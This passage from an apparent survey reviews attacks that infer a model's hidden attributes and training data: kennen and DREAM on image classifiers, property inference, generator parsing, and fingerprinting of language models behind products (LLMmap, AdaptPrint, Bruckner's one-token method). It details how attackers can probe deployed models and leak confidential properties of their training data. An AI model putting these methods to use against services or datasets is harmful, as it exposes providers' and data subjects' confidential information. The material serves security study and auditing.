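They concluded that failing to cover a few attributes is not too damaging. That seems fair for a single attribute, but in both cases where they also shifted a second, kennen-io lost at least another eleven points. Every network in the tests also had the same basic structure and learned from MNIST digits for 100 passes, with the same learning rate (the size of each training step). A company's classifier could differ from the reference models in all of these respects at once.

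### Unfamiliar training images

Different training images reduce accuracy much more. Li and colleagues trained a kennen metamodel on classifiers that had learned from cartoons. Its accuracy fell from about 80% to about 40% on victims that had learned from photographs or sketches, where guessing would give 39.8%. The victims all had the same architecture.

As they describe it, the test used only one victim per style. With nine attributes to predict, accuracy on one victim can only be a multiple of about 11%, so the two figures are rough. Accuracy was also close to chance in their larger tests, which used 1,000 victims per style.

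A plausible reason is that the image style affects the outputs more than the network's attributes do. Suppose a metamodel has learned that networks with dropout spread their probabilities more evenly across the classes. A network trained on photographs may do the same when it receives a cartoon, because its training data contained no cartoons. The metamodel would then predict dropout whether or not the network used it.

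Research on membership inference, the task of working out whether a record was in a model's training data, gives mixed evidence on whether data generally matters more than architecture. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) predicts how vulnerable an image classifier is to membership inference. The typical error was 0.038 to 0.047 on architectures left out of the fit, almost as low as on familiar ones, and 0.062 to 0.076 on left-out datasets. The predictions still ranked the models within each dataset well.

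On the other hand, *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) found that a mismatch in architecture alone can ruin an attack. With 128 reference models of the wrong architecture, the attacks lost nearly 93% of their performance at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That false-alarm rate is very strict, and the attack has to classify individual records, so small differences between models matter more than they do when sorting models into a few groups.

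### How DREAM hides the image style

Li and colleagues designed DREAM, released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024, for victims whose training images are unknown. The method is meant to remove traces of image style from a model's answers before a classifier uses them to predict the model's attributes.

The attacker first needs several sets of images, called domains, that show the same classes in different styles. Li and colleagues used photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, including dogs and elephants, and trained 10,000 networks on each style. The networks vary in eight of kennen's attributes and in whether they use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard range. In each test, the victims are trained on one style and the reference models on the other two.

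Every model receives the same 100 query images, half from each of the two reference styles. Each model returns seven probabilities per image, so its answers form a list of 700 numbers. A small network, the encoder, compresses this list to 128 numbers.

An attribute classifier then predicts the nine attributes from the 128 numbers, and a separate discriminator for each reference style uses the same numbers to estimate the probability that the model was trained on that style. Training improves the classifier and the discriminators at these tasks, and adjusts the encoder so that the classifier succeeds and the discriminators fail. If the discriminators cannot tell a model trained on cartoons from one trained on photographs, the 128 numbers contain little information about style that could mislead the classifier.

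Added up over the m reference styles, the objective is:

min_{G,Φ} max_{D_1,…,D_m} Σ_i [ E_{o∼O_i} log D_i(G(o)) + Σ_{j≠i} E_{o∼O_j} log(1 − D_i(G(o))) ] + λ E[ L(Φ(G(o)), y) ]

Here, o is a model's list of answers, O_i is the collection of such lists from models trained on style i, G is the encoder, D_i is the discriminator for style i, and Φ is the attribute classifier. L is the cross-entropy loss for the true attributes y, and λ sets the weight of attribute prediction relative to hiding the style.

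Suppose the first discriminator gives a probability of 90% to models of its own style and 10% to models of the other. Its part of the sum is log 0.9 + log 0.9 = −0.21. If the encoder removes all information about the style, the discriminator can do no better than output 50% every time, and its part falls to log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −1.39. Training adjusts the discriminators to raise the sum and the encoder to lower it.

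An encoder could fool every discriminator by returning the same 128 numbers for all models, but then the attribute classifier could only guess. The λ term prevents this. Li and colleagues note that the best balance differs between attributes, which may be why simpler methods sometimes beat DREAM on a single attribute.

The method also relies on every style having a similar mix of attributes. If all the cartoon models used tanh and all the photograph models used ReLU, an encoder that hid the style would have to hide the activation function too. An attacker who trains the reference models can avoid this, but someone who downloads ready-made models may not be able to.

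To see whether the encoder worked, Li and colleagues drew t-SNE maps of its output, with sketches as the victims' style. Early in training, the models clustered by style. After ten passes, the sketch models had moved closer to the others, although the encoder had never trained on a sketch model.

### What DREAM gains

The table gives the average accuracy over the nine attributes. The kennen variant uses the same reference models and queries as DREAM but no discriminators. The last four rows come from a second experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained 10,000 networks on each of four collections of handwritten digits and held out one collection at a time.

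| Victims' training images | Guessing | kennen variant | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 39.8 | 47.5 | 52.4 |
| Cartoons | 39.8 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Sketches | 39.8 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| MNIST digits | 39.8 | 50.2 | 53.5 |
| EMNIST digits | 39.8 | 50.1 | 56.9 |
| DIDA digits | 39.8 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| USPS digits | 39.8 | 44.2 | 48.0 |

DREAM's advantage is too large to be luck. The smallest advantage in the table is 2.8 points, whereas with 1,000 victims per test, chance would typically move an average over nine attributes by about half a point. The advantage is also hard to achieve. Li and colleagues tried four existing methods for distribution shift, developed mainly for images, and the best scored 48.0% on photograph victims, 45.9% on cartoons and 44.5% on sketches, at most about a point better than the kennen variant.

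In practice, though, the gain is small. Random guessing gets 3.6 of the nine attributes right on average, while DREAM gets between 4.4 and 4.7 right on the photograph, cartoon and sketch victims. If DREAM's errors on different attributes were independent, it would get all nine right for a photograph victim only about once in 400 attempts, compared with once in 5,184 for guessing.

When the victim was trained on cartoon images, DREAM's gain over guessing was between a fifth and a third of the gain behind kennen's accuracy of roughly 80%. Kennen-io kept 70% to 92% of that gain when the victim differed from the reference models only in architecture, training settings or the part of MNIST used for training.

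Some attributes are much easier to infer than average. On EMNIST victims, DREAM detected batch normalisation with 91.0% accuracy and max pooling with 74.2%, where guessing gives 50%. But on DIDA victims, its accuracy for batch normalisation was only 59.7%. An attacker with one unknown victim cannot tell which of these cases applies, so even a usually accurate prediction is hard to trust.

The networks in the picture experiment were also weak classifiers. Their median accuracy was around 60% for photographs and cartoons and around 56% for sketches, while Oh and colleagues discarded every digit classifier below 98%. A commercial service would probably be much more accurate than any of these reference models, which adds another kind of shift. These results don't show whether higher accuracy would make its attributes easier or harder to infer.

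Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker doesn't know all the classes. They trained the reference models without dogs and elephants, while the victims were trained on sketches of all seven classes. DREAM's accuracy fell from 51.5% to 50.0%, still above the 43.3% that the kennen variant reached with all seven classes. So an incomplete list of classes seems to matter much less than the wrong image style.

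Another test gave the reference models and the victims different combinations of attributes, and DREAM scored 51.5% on photograph victims. This result is hard to rely on because, in the 2023 version of the paper, the accuracies for all nine attributes are within 0.3 points of those for *sketch* victims in the main experiment, and three match to two decimal places. Two separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so the figures may have come from the wrong experiment.

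An attacker could instead find out what kind of images the victim learned from and then train reference models on similar ones. *Finding Input Data Domains of Image Classification Models with Hard-Label Black-Box Access* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2024) addresses the first step, for an investigator who has seized a model or found one without documentation. The second step takes a lot of computation because the attacker must train thousands of new networks for each new kind of victim. DREAM is appealing because it can use the same reference models for many victims, as long as the classes are similar.

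### When the right answer is not on the list

A metamodel can only predict values from a fixed list, and even a perfect method for removing style would not change that. If the victim uses GELU, an activation function common in language models, a metamodel trained on kennen's four activation functions may predict one of those four with high confidence, because its confidence only measures how likely each listed value is relative to the others.

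Oh and colleagues avoided this problem by not scoring the attributes they had shifted. This was a reasonable way to measure how well the other predictions held up, but the 70% to 92% therefore covers only attributes the metamodel could have predicted correctly. In the test with deeper victims, the metamodel would have reported two or three convolutional layers for every network with four.

A collection of reference models that lacks one value can lack others as a result. If all of its networks were trained on a quarter of the data and the victim was trained on half, the metamodel can identify neither how much data the victim was trained on nor which part.

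Predicting numerical attributes as numbers would partly solve this problem. A metamodel trained on networks with two and three layers could then at least predict a depth of four. Oh et al. and Li et al., however, treated depth and batch size as unordered categories. Numerical prediction doesn't work for activation functions or optimisers, which have no natural order.

The other option is to let the metamodel output "none of these". Researchers who identify which generator produced an image have worked on this more than those who study attribute inference. *Face-trace* (2026), on artificial faces, describes the usual approach, in which a classifier learns to recognise the known generators and a separate score measures how unfamiliar an image looks. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system attributes the image to an unknown generator.

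*Face-trace* uses an energy score, normally defined as −log Σ_i exp(z_i), where z_i is the classifier's logit for generator i. A picture with logits of 6, 1, 0 and 0 has an energy of −6.0, and one with logits of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 has an energy of −1.9. With a threshold of −4, the system would attribute the first picture to the first generator and reject the second.

Rejecting unknown models works fairly well for image generators. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) trained a classifier on 17 generators and tested it with 10 others, repeating this for five random splits. The classifier identified known generators with 95.8% accuracy, and its combined score for naming known generators and rejecting unknown ones was 0.875 out of 1. It did worst on fine-tuned versions of known generators, which it attributed with high confidence to a related known generator.

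A metamodel might make the same mistake with an activation function that closely resembles ELU. Unfamiliar image styles are also a problem, though a less pressing one for generators. They make *every* answer look unusual, so a metamodel with a rejection threshold might not identify the activation function of a sketch classifier even if it were plain ReLU. None of these methods provides a way to tell an unfamiliar attribute from an unfamiliar dataset.

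Rejecting a source also doesn't identify it, as *Proto-LeakNet* (2025) points out about its own tests on faces. An answer of "none of the four activation functions" may be less misleading than a wrong one, but it gives an attacker very little information.

### Work since DREAM

DREAM seems to have no direct successor that predicts the training attributes of image classifiers under distribution shift. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) discusses only the work of Oh and colleagues in its section on metamodels. It names victims with very different architectures as a limitation.

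More recent work studies generators, although *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) still describes the research on unknown generators as a small body of work. Some of this work identifies a generator's architecture instead of the specific model, which is closer to attribute inference. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) tests its method on 29 unseen generators and normally judges eight pictures from the same source together. A metamodel could also judge a victim's answers together, since it receives many from each victim.

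Tests on familiar models can be misleading. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) examined whether the number of tokens that different services count for the same prompts reveals which language models belong to the same family. The method was perfect on the models used to develop it. On a held-out set, it could assess only half of the pairs, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs. The paper recommends fixing all thresholds before testing on new models.

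An attacker can infer a model's architecture without reference models. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compute the structure of a convolutional network from its outputs. A ReLU network F is linear within small regions of its input space, so F(x + δ) + F(x − δ) − 2F(x) is zero when δ is small enough that all three inputs lie in one region. At a point x where a unit switches on or off, the sum is nonzero for most δ. The attacker solves equations from many such δ to find that unit's weights up to a constant factor.

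In a convolutional layer without pooling, these weights are zero except on the small patch of the image that the unit takes as input. If the patch is seven pixels across, the kernel size is 7, even if the attacker expected only 3 or 5. The spacing between patches shows how far the kernel moves at each step, and the attacker can infer pooling and the number of channels (how many different kernels the layer applies) from other patterns. Liu and colleagues exactly recovered the architecture of every network they tested, both from raw scores and from hard labels.

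Their method still assumes ReLU and a standard sequence of convolutional and fully connected layers. It also does not recover the optimiser, the batch size or dropout, because these affect only training, not the structure of the finished network.

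## Inferring training data, and reading other kinds of output

Training data, like the optimiser, is not visible in a network's structure, but it affects the network's outputs. Kennen could tell which quarter of MNIST a digit classifier had been trained on. A company would usually worry more about revealing what its data contains, such as the share of its customers who have low incomes. Property inference predicts this kind of fact about a whole training set, whereas membership inference predicts whether a particular record was in it.

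### A classifier trained on classifiers

*Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici et al., 2013) introduced property inference four years before kennen, using a similar method. The attacker assembles many training sets, some with a given property and some without, trains a classifier on each, and trains a "meta-classifier" to tell the two groups of classifiers apart. But the meta-classifier's input is each classifier's internal parameters, not its outputs. Ateniese and colleagues considered this access realistic because vendors often ship a classifier inside software that a buyer can take apart.

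In one experiment, Ateniese and colleagues used a meta-classifier to infer whether a speech recogniser had been trained only on speakers of Indian English. The recogniser contained a small statistical model for each phoneme (a unit of speech sound), and the meta-classifier classified these models one at a time. It was right for 91% of 1,016 phoneme models, and for 306 of 314 when the researchers kept only the five phonemes that best separated the accents.

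The other target sorted internet traffic, and the property was whether its web training examples came from Google's search engine. The meta-classifier was 96% accurate, but two things made its task easier. The target was a support vector machine, a classifier that stores some of its training examples as part of the model, so the meta-classifier only had to recognise Google traffic in those stored examples. Also, the web examples in each training set were either all from Google or all from elsewhere.

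### Property inference from answers alone

Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020), in *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can infer properties of the training data without access to the model's internals. They imagined two banks that train a model on their combined customer records, using cryptography that hides each bank's records from the other. Both banks can then query the model, and one wants to know what kind of customers the other has.

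In one experiment, each party contributed 2,000 US census records, and the model learned to predict a person's education level, in four classes. The attacker wanted to know whether the other party's records were split 33:67 or 67:33 between two income groups. The attack takes four steps:

1. From 10,000 similar records, the attacker draws training sets for 100 reference models, half with each split. The attacker adds their own 2,000 records to each set and trains a model on it.
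2. Every reference model receives the same 1,000 records as queries. Four probabilities per record make a list of 4,000 numbers.
3. The attacker trains a metamodel on these lists to predict the split. Logistic regression, the formula in the earlier dropout example, is enough.
4. The attacker sends the same 1,000 records to the joint model and gives its answers to the metamodel.

The metamodel was right 98% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Removing the income column before training only lowered its accuracy to 96%, because nine of the eleven other columns were correlated with income. Accuracy was much lower on other data. For the gender of patients in a set of medical records, it was 61% with the gender column and 59% without it.

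To see what makes the attack work, Zhang and colleagues added an artificial column to the data and controlled what it was correlated with. The attack's accuracy was at least 74% when the column was related to what the model predicts, and above 90% when all the training data also belonged to the victim. Accuracy was usually close to guessing when the column was unrelated to what the model predicts.

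The real data doesn't fit this pattern neatly. In the census records, accuracy for gender was 81% without the gender column, although gender and education were almost uncorrelated. This is possibly because a job title predicts education differently for men and women. A model trained mostly on men would then learn a different rule, even if both groups had the same average education.

These figures probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice. The attacker's 10,000 records came from the same collection as the victim's, and the attacker had to choose between two very different splits. A real attacker would have to find similar data elsewhere, and kennen's accuracy fell sharply when its reference models were trained on a different kind of image.

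### What a language model's patients reveal

Language models can reveal their training data more directly, because they generate text that resembles it. Huang, Yadav and colleagues tested this in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), using ChatDoctor, a collection of conversations between patients and doctors. They fine-tuned (further trained) three open models, Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3, on sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women.

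Their simplest attack doesn't use a metamodel. The attacker writes an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", has the model complete it thousands of times, and counts how many of the generated patients are women. For Llama-3, the average error was between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points, and 500 samples were enough to bring it below 2 points.

That result is for models that learned to predict whole conversations. Many developers train a chatbot only on the replies, but a patient's gender mostly appears in the patient's own words. For Llama-1 fine-tuned only on replies, the attack was off by 37 percentage points when the true share of women was 30%, by 15 points when it was 50%, and by 1 point when it was 70%. It estimated that about two-thirds of the patients were women regardless of the true share. About 64% of the patients that Llama-1 invented before fine-tuning were women,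 so the attack was mostly measuring the original model.

A topic's share of the conversations is easier to estimate when doctors also mention the topic. Digestive disorders came up in 12.7% of another set of conversations, and the same attack estimated that share to within 4 percentage points even for models trained only on the replies.

For gender, Huang and colleagues had more success with a metamodel. They fine-tuned five or six reference models for each of seven shares of women in the training data, from 20% to 80%, and generated about 300,000 texts from each model. The metamodel, a set of decision trees, predicts the share of women from how often certain words appear. For Llama-1, these words included "spotting" and "ovaries".

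On models trained only on replies, the attack's average error was 8.5 points for Llama-1, 8.8 for Llama-3 and 13.1 for Pythia. Always answering "50%" would give an average error of 13.3 points on these three shares, so the attack on Pythia was barely better than that. It also helps to know which model the victim started from. When the reference models came from Llama-3 and the victim from Llama-1, the error at true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 points to about 20, which is no better than always answering "50%".

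A follow-up, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), proposes training the finished model to invent patients in a different proportion, such as the public average. In one version, the model generates a batch of texts and receives a reward for those about women if the batch has too few women, or for those about men if it has too many. Huang and colleagues report that this works against both attacks while keeping the model useful. However, the owner has to decide in advance which property to hide. The training also adjusts only the proportion of invented patients, so it protects against the word-count attack only if the model keeps describing men and women in roughly the same words.

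### Working backwards from a generated image

An investigator who finds a fake photograph online may be unable to query the model that made it. In *Reverse Engineering of Generative Models*, Asnani, Yin and colleagues (2021) tried to infer from a single generated image how its generator was built, a task they called model parsing. Facebook AI's *Reverse engineering generative models from a single deepfake image* compares this to recognising the parts of an unfamiliar car's engine by its sound.

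They collected 1,000 images from each of 116 generators. For each generator, they recorded 15 facts about its architecture, such as the number of layers, and noted which of 10 types of loss function (cross-entropy, for example) it was trained with. Most of the generators were GANs, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones. None were diffusion models, which soon became the dominant type.

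The first of the method's two parts, a fingerprint network, takes an image and outputs a faint pattern of the same size, which is meant to be the trace that the generator left. The true pattern is unknown, so there are no correct answers to train on. Instead, training favours patterns with properties that earlier research had found in such traces. The pattern should be weak, consist of fine detail rather than broad shading, repeat across the image, and have similar strength horizontally and vertically.

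A parsing network then predicts the generator's attributes from the pattern. Since many generators have similar designs, Asnani and colleagues first grouped them by their attributes. One branch of the network predicts the typical values for the generator's group, and another predicts how this generator differs from them. If a group averages 30 layers and the second branch predicts 4 more, the network's prediction is 34 layers.

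Asnani and colleagues trained the system on 104 generators and tested it on the other 12, repeating this with four different test sets. The table compares it with always guessing the average or most common value, and with the same system trained on shuffled labels. Errors are scaled so that 1 is the full range of an attribute.

| Method | Numerical attributes (average error) | Other architecture attributes (% correct) | Loss functions (% correct) |
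|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 0.184 | 57.5 | 71.6 |
| Average or most common value | 0.164 | 60.4 | 73.6 |
| Fingerprint and parsing networks | 0.149 | 70.6 | 79.2 |

The system learns only a little about generators it has never seen. The number of layers ranged from 5 to 95, so an error of 0.149 would mean missing by about 13 layers, compared with about 15 for always guessing the average. Asnani and colleagues suggested that practical use would require an error below 0.1, which the system did not achieve.

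Kennen's metamodel predicted each attribute separately, even when one attribute determined another. *Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network* (2023) instead connects 37 hyperparameters of image generators in a graph, so that the network can learn how they depend on each other.

### Working backwards from an attack

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether the alteration reveals which kind of classifier the attacker used to make it. The investigator sees only the altered image and never queries the classifier.

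The simplest attack they studied, FGSM, shows why this might work:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x; θ))

Here x is the original image, L is the error of a classifier with weights θ, and ∇_x L is the gradient of that error with respect to the pixels. The attacker changes each pixel's value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the error. The added pattern therefore depends on the classifier's weights and on whatever shaped them.

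Yao and colleagues trained 135 classifiers, one for every combination of five architectures, three kernel sizes, three activation functions and three levels of sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). They attacked these classifiers in seven ways and trained a small network, the parser, to predict the four attributes from the results. The table gives the parser's average accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with the architecture fixed. Guessing gives 33.3%.

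| Attack | How it finds the alteration | Altered image | Estimated alteration | True alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step along the gradient | 78.8 | 94.2 | 96.9 |
| PGD | Many small steps along the gradient | 66.6 | 83.2 | 95.1 |
| CW | Gradient search for a very small alteration | 35.4 | 64.5 | 96.7 |
| NES | Gradient estimated from queries | 40.8 | 58.9 | 83.3 |
| Square | Random search | 38.9 | 44.1 | 44.4 |

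For the last column, the investigator needs the original image to subtract. Without it, a second network has to estimate the alteration, which works well for FGSM and less well for subtler attacks. Square reveals little even with the true alteration, because it tries random changes and keeps those that work, without using the gradient. The PGD and Square rows use the versions that limit how much any single pixel can change.

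The high figures also come from an easy test. The parser was tested on new images from classifiers it had already seen in training. With only one classifier for each combination of attributes, it could have learned to recognise 27 individual networks instead of their attributes. Kennen, by contrast, was tested on networks it had never seen.

The parser is less accurate on types of attack it wasn't trained on, unless they resemble ones from its training. Training on a mixture of attacks helps, except with the Square attack. The parser also does worse when the attacked classifier was trained to resist such attacks, probably because the gradients of these classifiers are weaker and less informative.

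Attackers often make an adversarial example on their own model and use it against someone else's. The parser then identifies the attributes of the attacker's model, not those of the model under attack. It rarely misclassified ReLU networks as tanh or ELU networks but often misclassified the level of sparsity. Attacks also transferred easily between networks that differed only in sparsity, presumably because their gradients are similar. So the attributes that are hardest to infer seem to matter least to the attack.

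### Working backwards from a distilled dataset

Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one that trains a network almost as well. One early method condensed the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 to 100. Recent methods train a network on the real data, record how its weights change, and adjust the synthetic images until training on them changes a network's weights in a similar way. Owners may publish such a dataset because they believe it protects the originals.

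*Turning Black Box into White Box* shows that the published images also contain traces of the network and the distillation algorithm that produced them. The attack infers the architecture from the released dataset, without querying the victim model or accessing it in any other way.

The attacker makes synthetic datasets from similar public images, using every combination of five distillation algorithms and four architectures. They train a standard network on each dataset and record its loss after each of 100 passes through the data. They then train a metamodel to identify the combination from this list of 100 losses, which plays the same role as the list of answers in kennen. The metamodel is trained on 500 lists for each of the 20 combinations. Its accuracy was above 75% in most tests, against 5% for guessing.

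The paper supports this with a theorem that if two datasets are similar enough, networks that start from the same weights and train on them will have similar losses at every step. This explains why datasets made in the same way produce similar lists. The attack also needs datasets made in different ways to produce different lists. The theorem does not show this, so the evidence for it is the experiment.

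Once the attacker knows the architecture, they can train a network of the same kind on the published dataset. The paper describes this as turning the black box into a white box, but the attacker can look inside only the network they trained, whose weights at best resemble the victim's.

### What the attacker needs

All of these methods except counting invented patients train a metamodel. They differ in the metamodel's input and in what else the attacker must have.

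| Work | What the attacker reads | What the attacker needs besides ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ateniese and colleagues | Numbers inside the model | A full copy of the model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Class probabilities | Similar data |
| Huang and colleagues, counting patients | Generated text | A rough idea of the training data |
| Huang and colleagues, counting words | Generated text | Similar data, the original model and the training method |
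| Asnani and colleagues | One generated image | Images from known generators; no queries |
| Yao and colleagues | One adversarial example | Attacks on known classifiers, and ideally the original image; no queries |
| *Turning Black Box into White Box* | Losses from training on a distilled dataset | The released dataset and similar images; no queries |

Only the attacks of Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues work through a model's ordinary interface. The last three methods send no queries, so a provider could not detect them by watching for suspicious ones. But the investigator has to work with whatever output already exists. Someone with a single fake photograph cannot ask the generator for another, whereas Kennen could design its own queries, which made it more accurate.

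## Identifying a language model and the software that runs it

Anyone who can query a language model can choose the inputs, as with kennen and digit classifiers, but training thousands of reference language models is too expensive. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported cost of over 100 million dollars for GPT-4 alone. Researchers instead download open models or pay to query closed ones, and usually try to identify which existing model is behind an interface. Identifying an open model reveals many of the attributes that kennen had to predict one by one, because anyone can look up the model's size and number of layers, while identifying a closed model reveals much less.

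Text answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the model's identity, and a metamodel has to identify the model despite this variation. Sampling is random, so the same question can get different answers. A company that builds a product on a model usually adds a system prompt that users cannot see. It may also insert retrieved documents into each query or tell the model to reason step by step.

### Eight questions

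Asking a language model to identify itself is unreliable. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tried this on 42 models, and only one gave its exact version. Phi-3-mini said it was GPT-4, and one of the Qwen2 models named DeepMind. The paper attributes such mistakes mostly to training on text generated by other companies' models. A system prompt can also tell a model to give a false name.

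A wrong answer is still useful if one model gives it reliably and others don't. Pasquini and colleagues look for queries q that make the first of these quantities large and the second small:

E_{v,v′} [ d( M_v(q), M_v′(q) ) ]

E_{s,s′} [ d( s(M_v(q)), s′(M_v(q)) ) ]

Here M_v is version v of a model, s and s′ are two ways of setting up an application around it, and d measures how different two answers are. The first average compares different models, and the second compares the same model across different applications.

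The query "Who created you?" did well on both criteria. So did harmful requests, because each model tends to refuse in its own words regardless of the system prompt. Other useful queries were ethical questions, such as "Is racism wrong?", and sentences that mix languages. A simple search picked a combination of eight queries from about 50 candidates.

LLMmap then turns each query and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers using an embedding model, a ready-made network that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. It joins each query's list to its answer's list, shortens the result to 384 numbers, and feeds all eight shortened lists to a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. A final layer identifies the model as one of the 42.

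To train this metamodel, Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 applications for each model, with varying system prompts and sampling settings. They tested it on applications whose system prompts were not in its training data. Its accuracy was 95.3% with all eight queries and about 90% with the first three, compared with 2.4% for guessing. Thirty random everyday requests also gave about 90%, so choosing queries carefully mainly reduces how many are needed.

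These figures come from an easier task than kennen's, because LLMmap had trained on the same 42 models it had to identify, though in different applications. A second version of LLMmap can also identify models it has not trained on. It learns to place answers from the same model close together and answers from different models far apart, so a user can add a new model to the database by querying it, without retraining. This version identified 91% of the models it had trained on and 81% of models that were in the database but not in its training data. An extra classifier was about 82% accurate at recognising whether a model was missing from the database.

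Others have had less success with LLMmap. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) tested it on services with 18 different system prompts, many of them long, and it picked the right model from 27 candidates only 36.6% of the time. They were promoting a competing method, but the gap is large. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether LLMmap could trace modified models to the models they came from, and it ranked the right parent first in 5 of 22 cases. This is harder because the modification may have changed the response patterns that LLMmap relies on.

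### Questions that depend on the answers

Fixed questions also look out of place in a specialised service. Li and colleagues ran a filter for off-topic queries, which flagged 133 of 144 pairings of an LLMmap question with a service, but only 3 of the 54 questions that AdaptPrint had written for the same services.

AdaptPrint works in four steps:

1. Another language model writes a question that suits the service. The answer should be fairly predictable but not trivial. A request for a love poem gets a different poem every time, while a question about who won a Nobel Prize gets the same name from almost every model.
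2. The victim and all the candidate models answer the question.
3. Each candidate receives the beginning of the victim's answer and continues it. AdaptPrint compares the continuation with what the victim actually wrote. It does this from three different starting points and counts the best two.
4. The question-writing model reads the victim's answer and writes a follow-up question. The victim and the candidates answer it with the earlier exchange in view.

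Each comparison of two answers gives equal weight to their similarity in meaning, measured with an embedding model, and their overlap in word sequences, measured as the number of sequences found in both answers divided by the number found in either. The method picks the candidate with the highest total.

The last two steps are meant to deal with the hidden system prompt. The prompt has already shaped the victim's answer, so a candidate that receives this answer has some of the same context, even though the prompt is unknown.

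With three initial questions, and therefore six queries to the victim, AdaptPrint named the right model in 80.6% of 216 tests and ranked it in the top five in 92.1%. With one initial question, accuracy was 56% to 66%. Comparing only the answers to the three initial questions, without steps 3 and 4, gave 61.6%. The adaptive steps therefore added 19 percentage points, but AdaptPrint would have beaten LLMmap without them.

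ZeroPrint, which Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reading Between the Lines*, came second at 48.1%. It measures how much a model's answer changes when someone replaces a few words in the question with near-synonyms. For a single unit with output y = f(wx + k), the slope is dy/dx = w·f′(wx + k), so the weight w appears directly as a factor. The output depends on w only through f, which can shrink the effect of differences in w. Shao and colleagues prove, for one such unit and with some approximations, that the slope contains more information about w than the output does. Whether this holds for a whole language model is an empirical question.

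AdaptPrint has trouble identifying models that write long answers. It identified Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 in fewer than 10 of 18 tests, because a long answer contains many word sequences that are missing from the answer it is compared with. A measure that ignores the extra length raised this to 13 of 18, but accuracy fell to 32.4% when Li and colleagues used it for every model. AdaptPrint also assumes that the same model answers every question, which is false if a service sends different questions to different models.

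### One-word answers

How often a model gives each answer when the same question is repeated can serve as its fingerprint. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 53.

Comparing two such fingerprints requires a distance between probability distributions. Bruckner uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

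JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_i P_i log₂(P_i / M_i) + ½ Σ_i Q_i log₂(Q_i / M_i), with M_i = (P_i + Q_i) / 2

P_i and Q_i are the probabilities that the two models give answer i, and M is the average of the two distributions. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

Suppose one model always answers 42, and another answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half. Their average distribution is 75% for 42 and 25% for 37. The first sum is log₂(1 / 0.75) = 0.415, since an answer with zero probability adds nothing. The second is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.208. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.311.

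Bruckner used ten tasks, such as naming a colour or flipping a coin, in four languages, which gives 40 answer distributions per model. The distance between two models is the average divergence between their corresponding distributions. Measuring 165 models cost less than 35 dollars. The distance between two halves of the same model's answers was typically 0.140, compared with 0.463 between answers from different models.

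An auditor can check whether an interface serves the advertised model by measuring its distance from a trusted copy and accepting the claim if the distance is below a threshold. With a lower threshold, the auditor accepts fewer false claims but rejects more true ones. When the threshold was set to make these two error rates equal, both were 7.3%. With only 8 of the 40 distributions, or about 120 queries, both were 10.6%.

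Real audits will probably do worse, because the two halves of a model's answers came from the same period and the same mix of providers. Two samples from one model were closer together than samples from two different models 97.1% of the time. The figure fell to 88.0% when the two samples from the same model came from different providers.

The fingerprints also contain information about a model's ancestry. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, leaving out the model itself, and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. This task is closer to kennen's, because the model being identified is not on the list. But extensive further training can remove this information. One Nvidia model derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

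Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked for single words too ("Name a smell", "Name a villain"), but scored the answers differently. For each known model, Parikh adds up

log [ ( n(c, a) + 0.1 ) / ( N(c) + 0.1 V(c) ) ]

over all the questions c and the victim's answers a. Here n(c, a) is how often the known model gave that answer, N(c) is how many answers it gave to the question in total, and V(c) is one more than the number of different answers that all models gave. The model with the highest sum wins.

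Suppose N is 8 and V is 20. If the victim answers "petrichor", a model that output that word six times out of eight gets a factor of 6.1 / 10 = 0.61, while a model that never output it gets 0.1 / 10 = 0.01. This one unusual word multiplies the odds of the first model over the second by 61.

With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of tests. On a slightly smaller set of questions, it scored 92%, while choosing the model with the smallest Jensen-Shannon divergence scored 65%. A single answer is too little to estimate a distribution from, but it is enough to compare how likely each model would be to give it. Adding a system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Like LLMmap's first version, the method cannot indicate that a model is not among its candidates.

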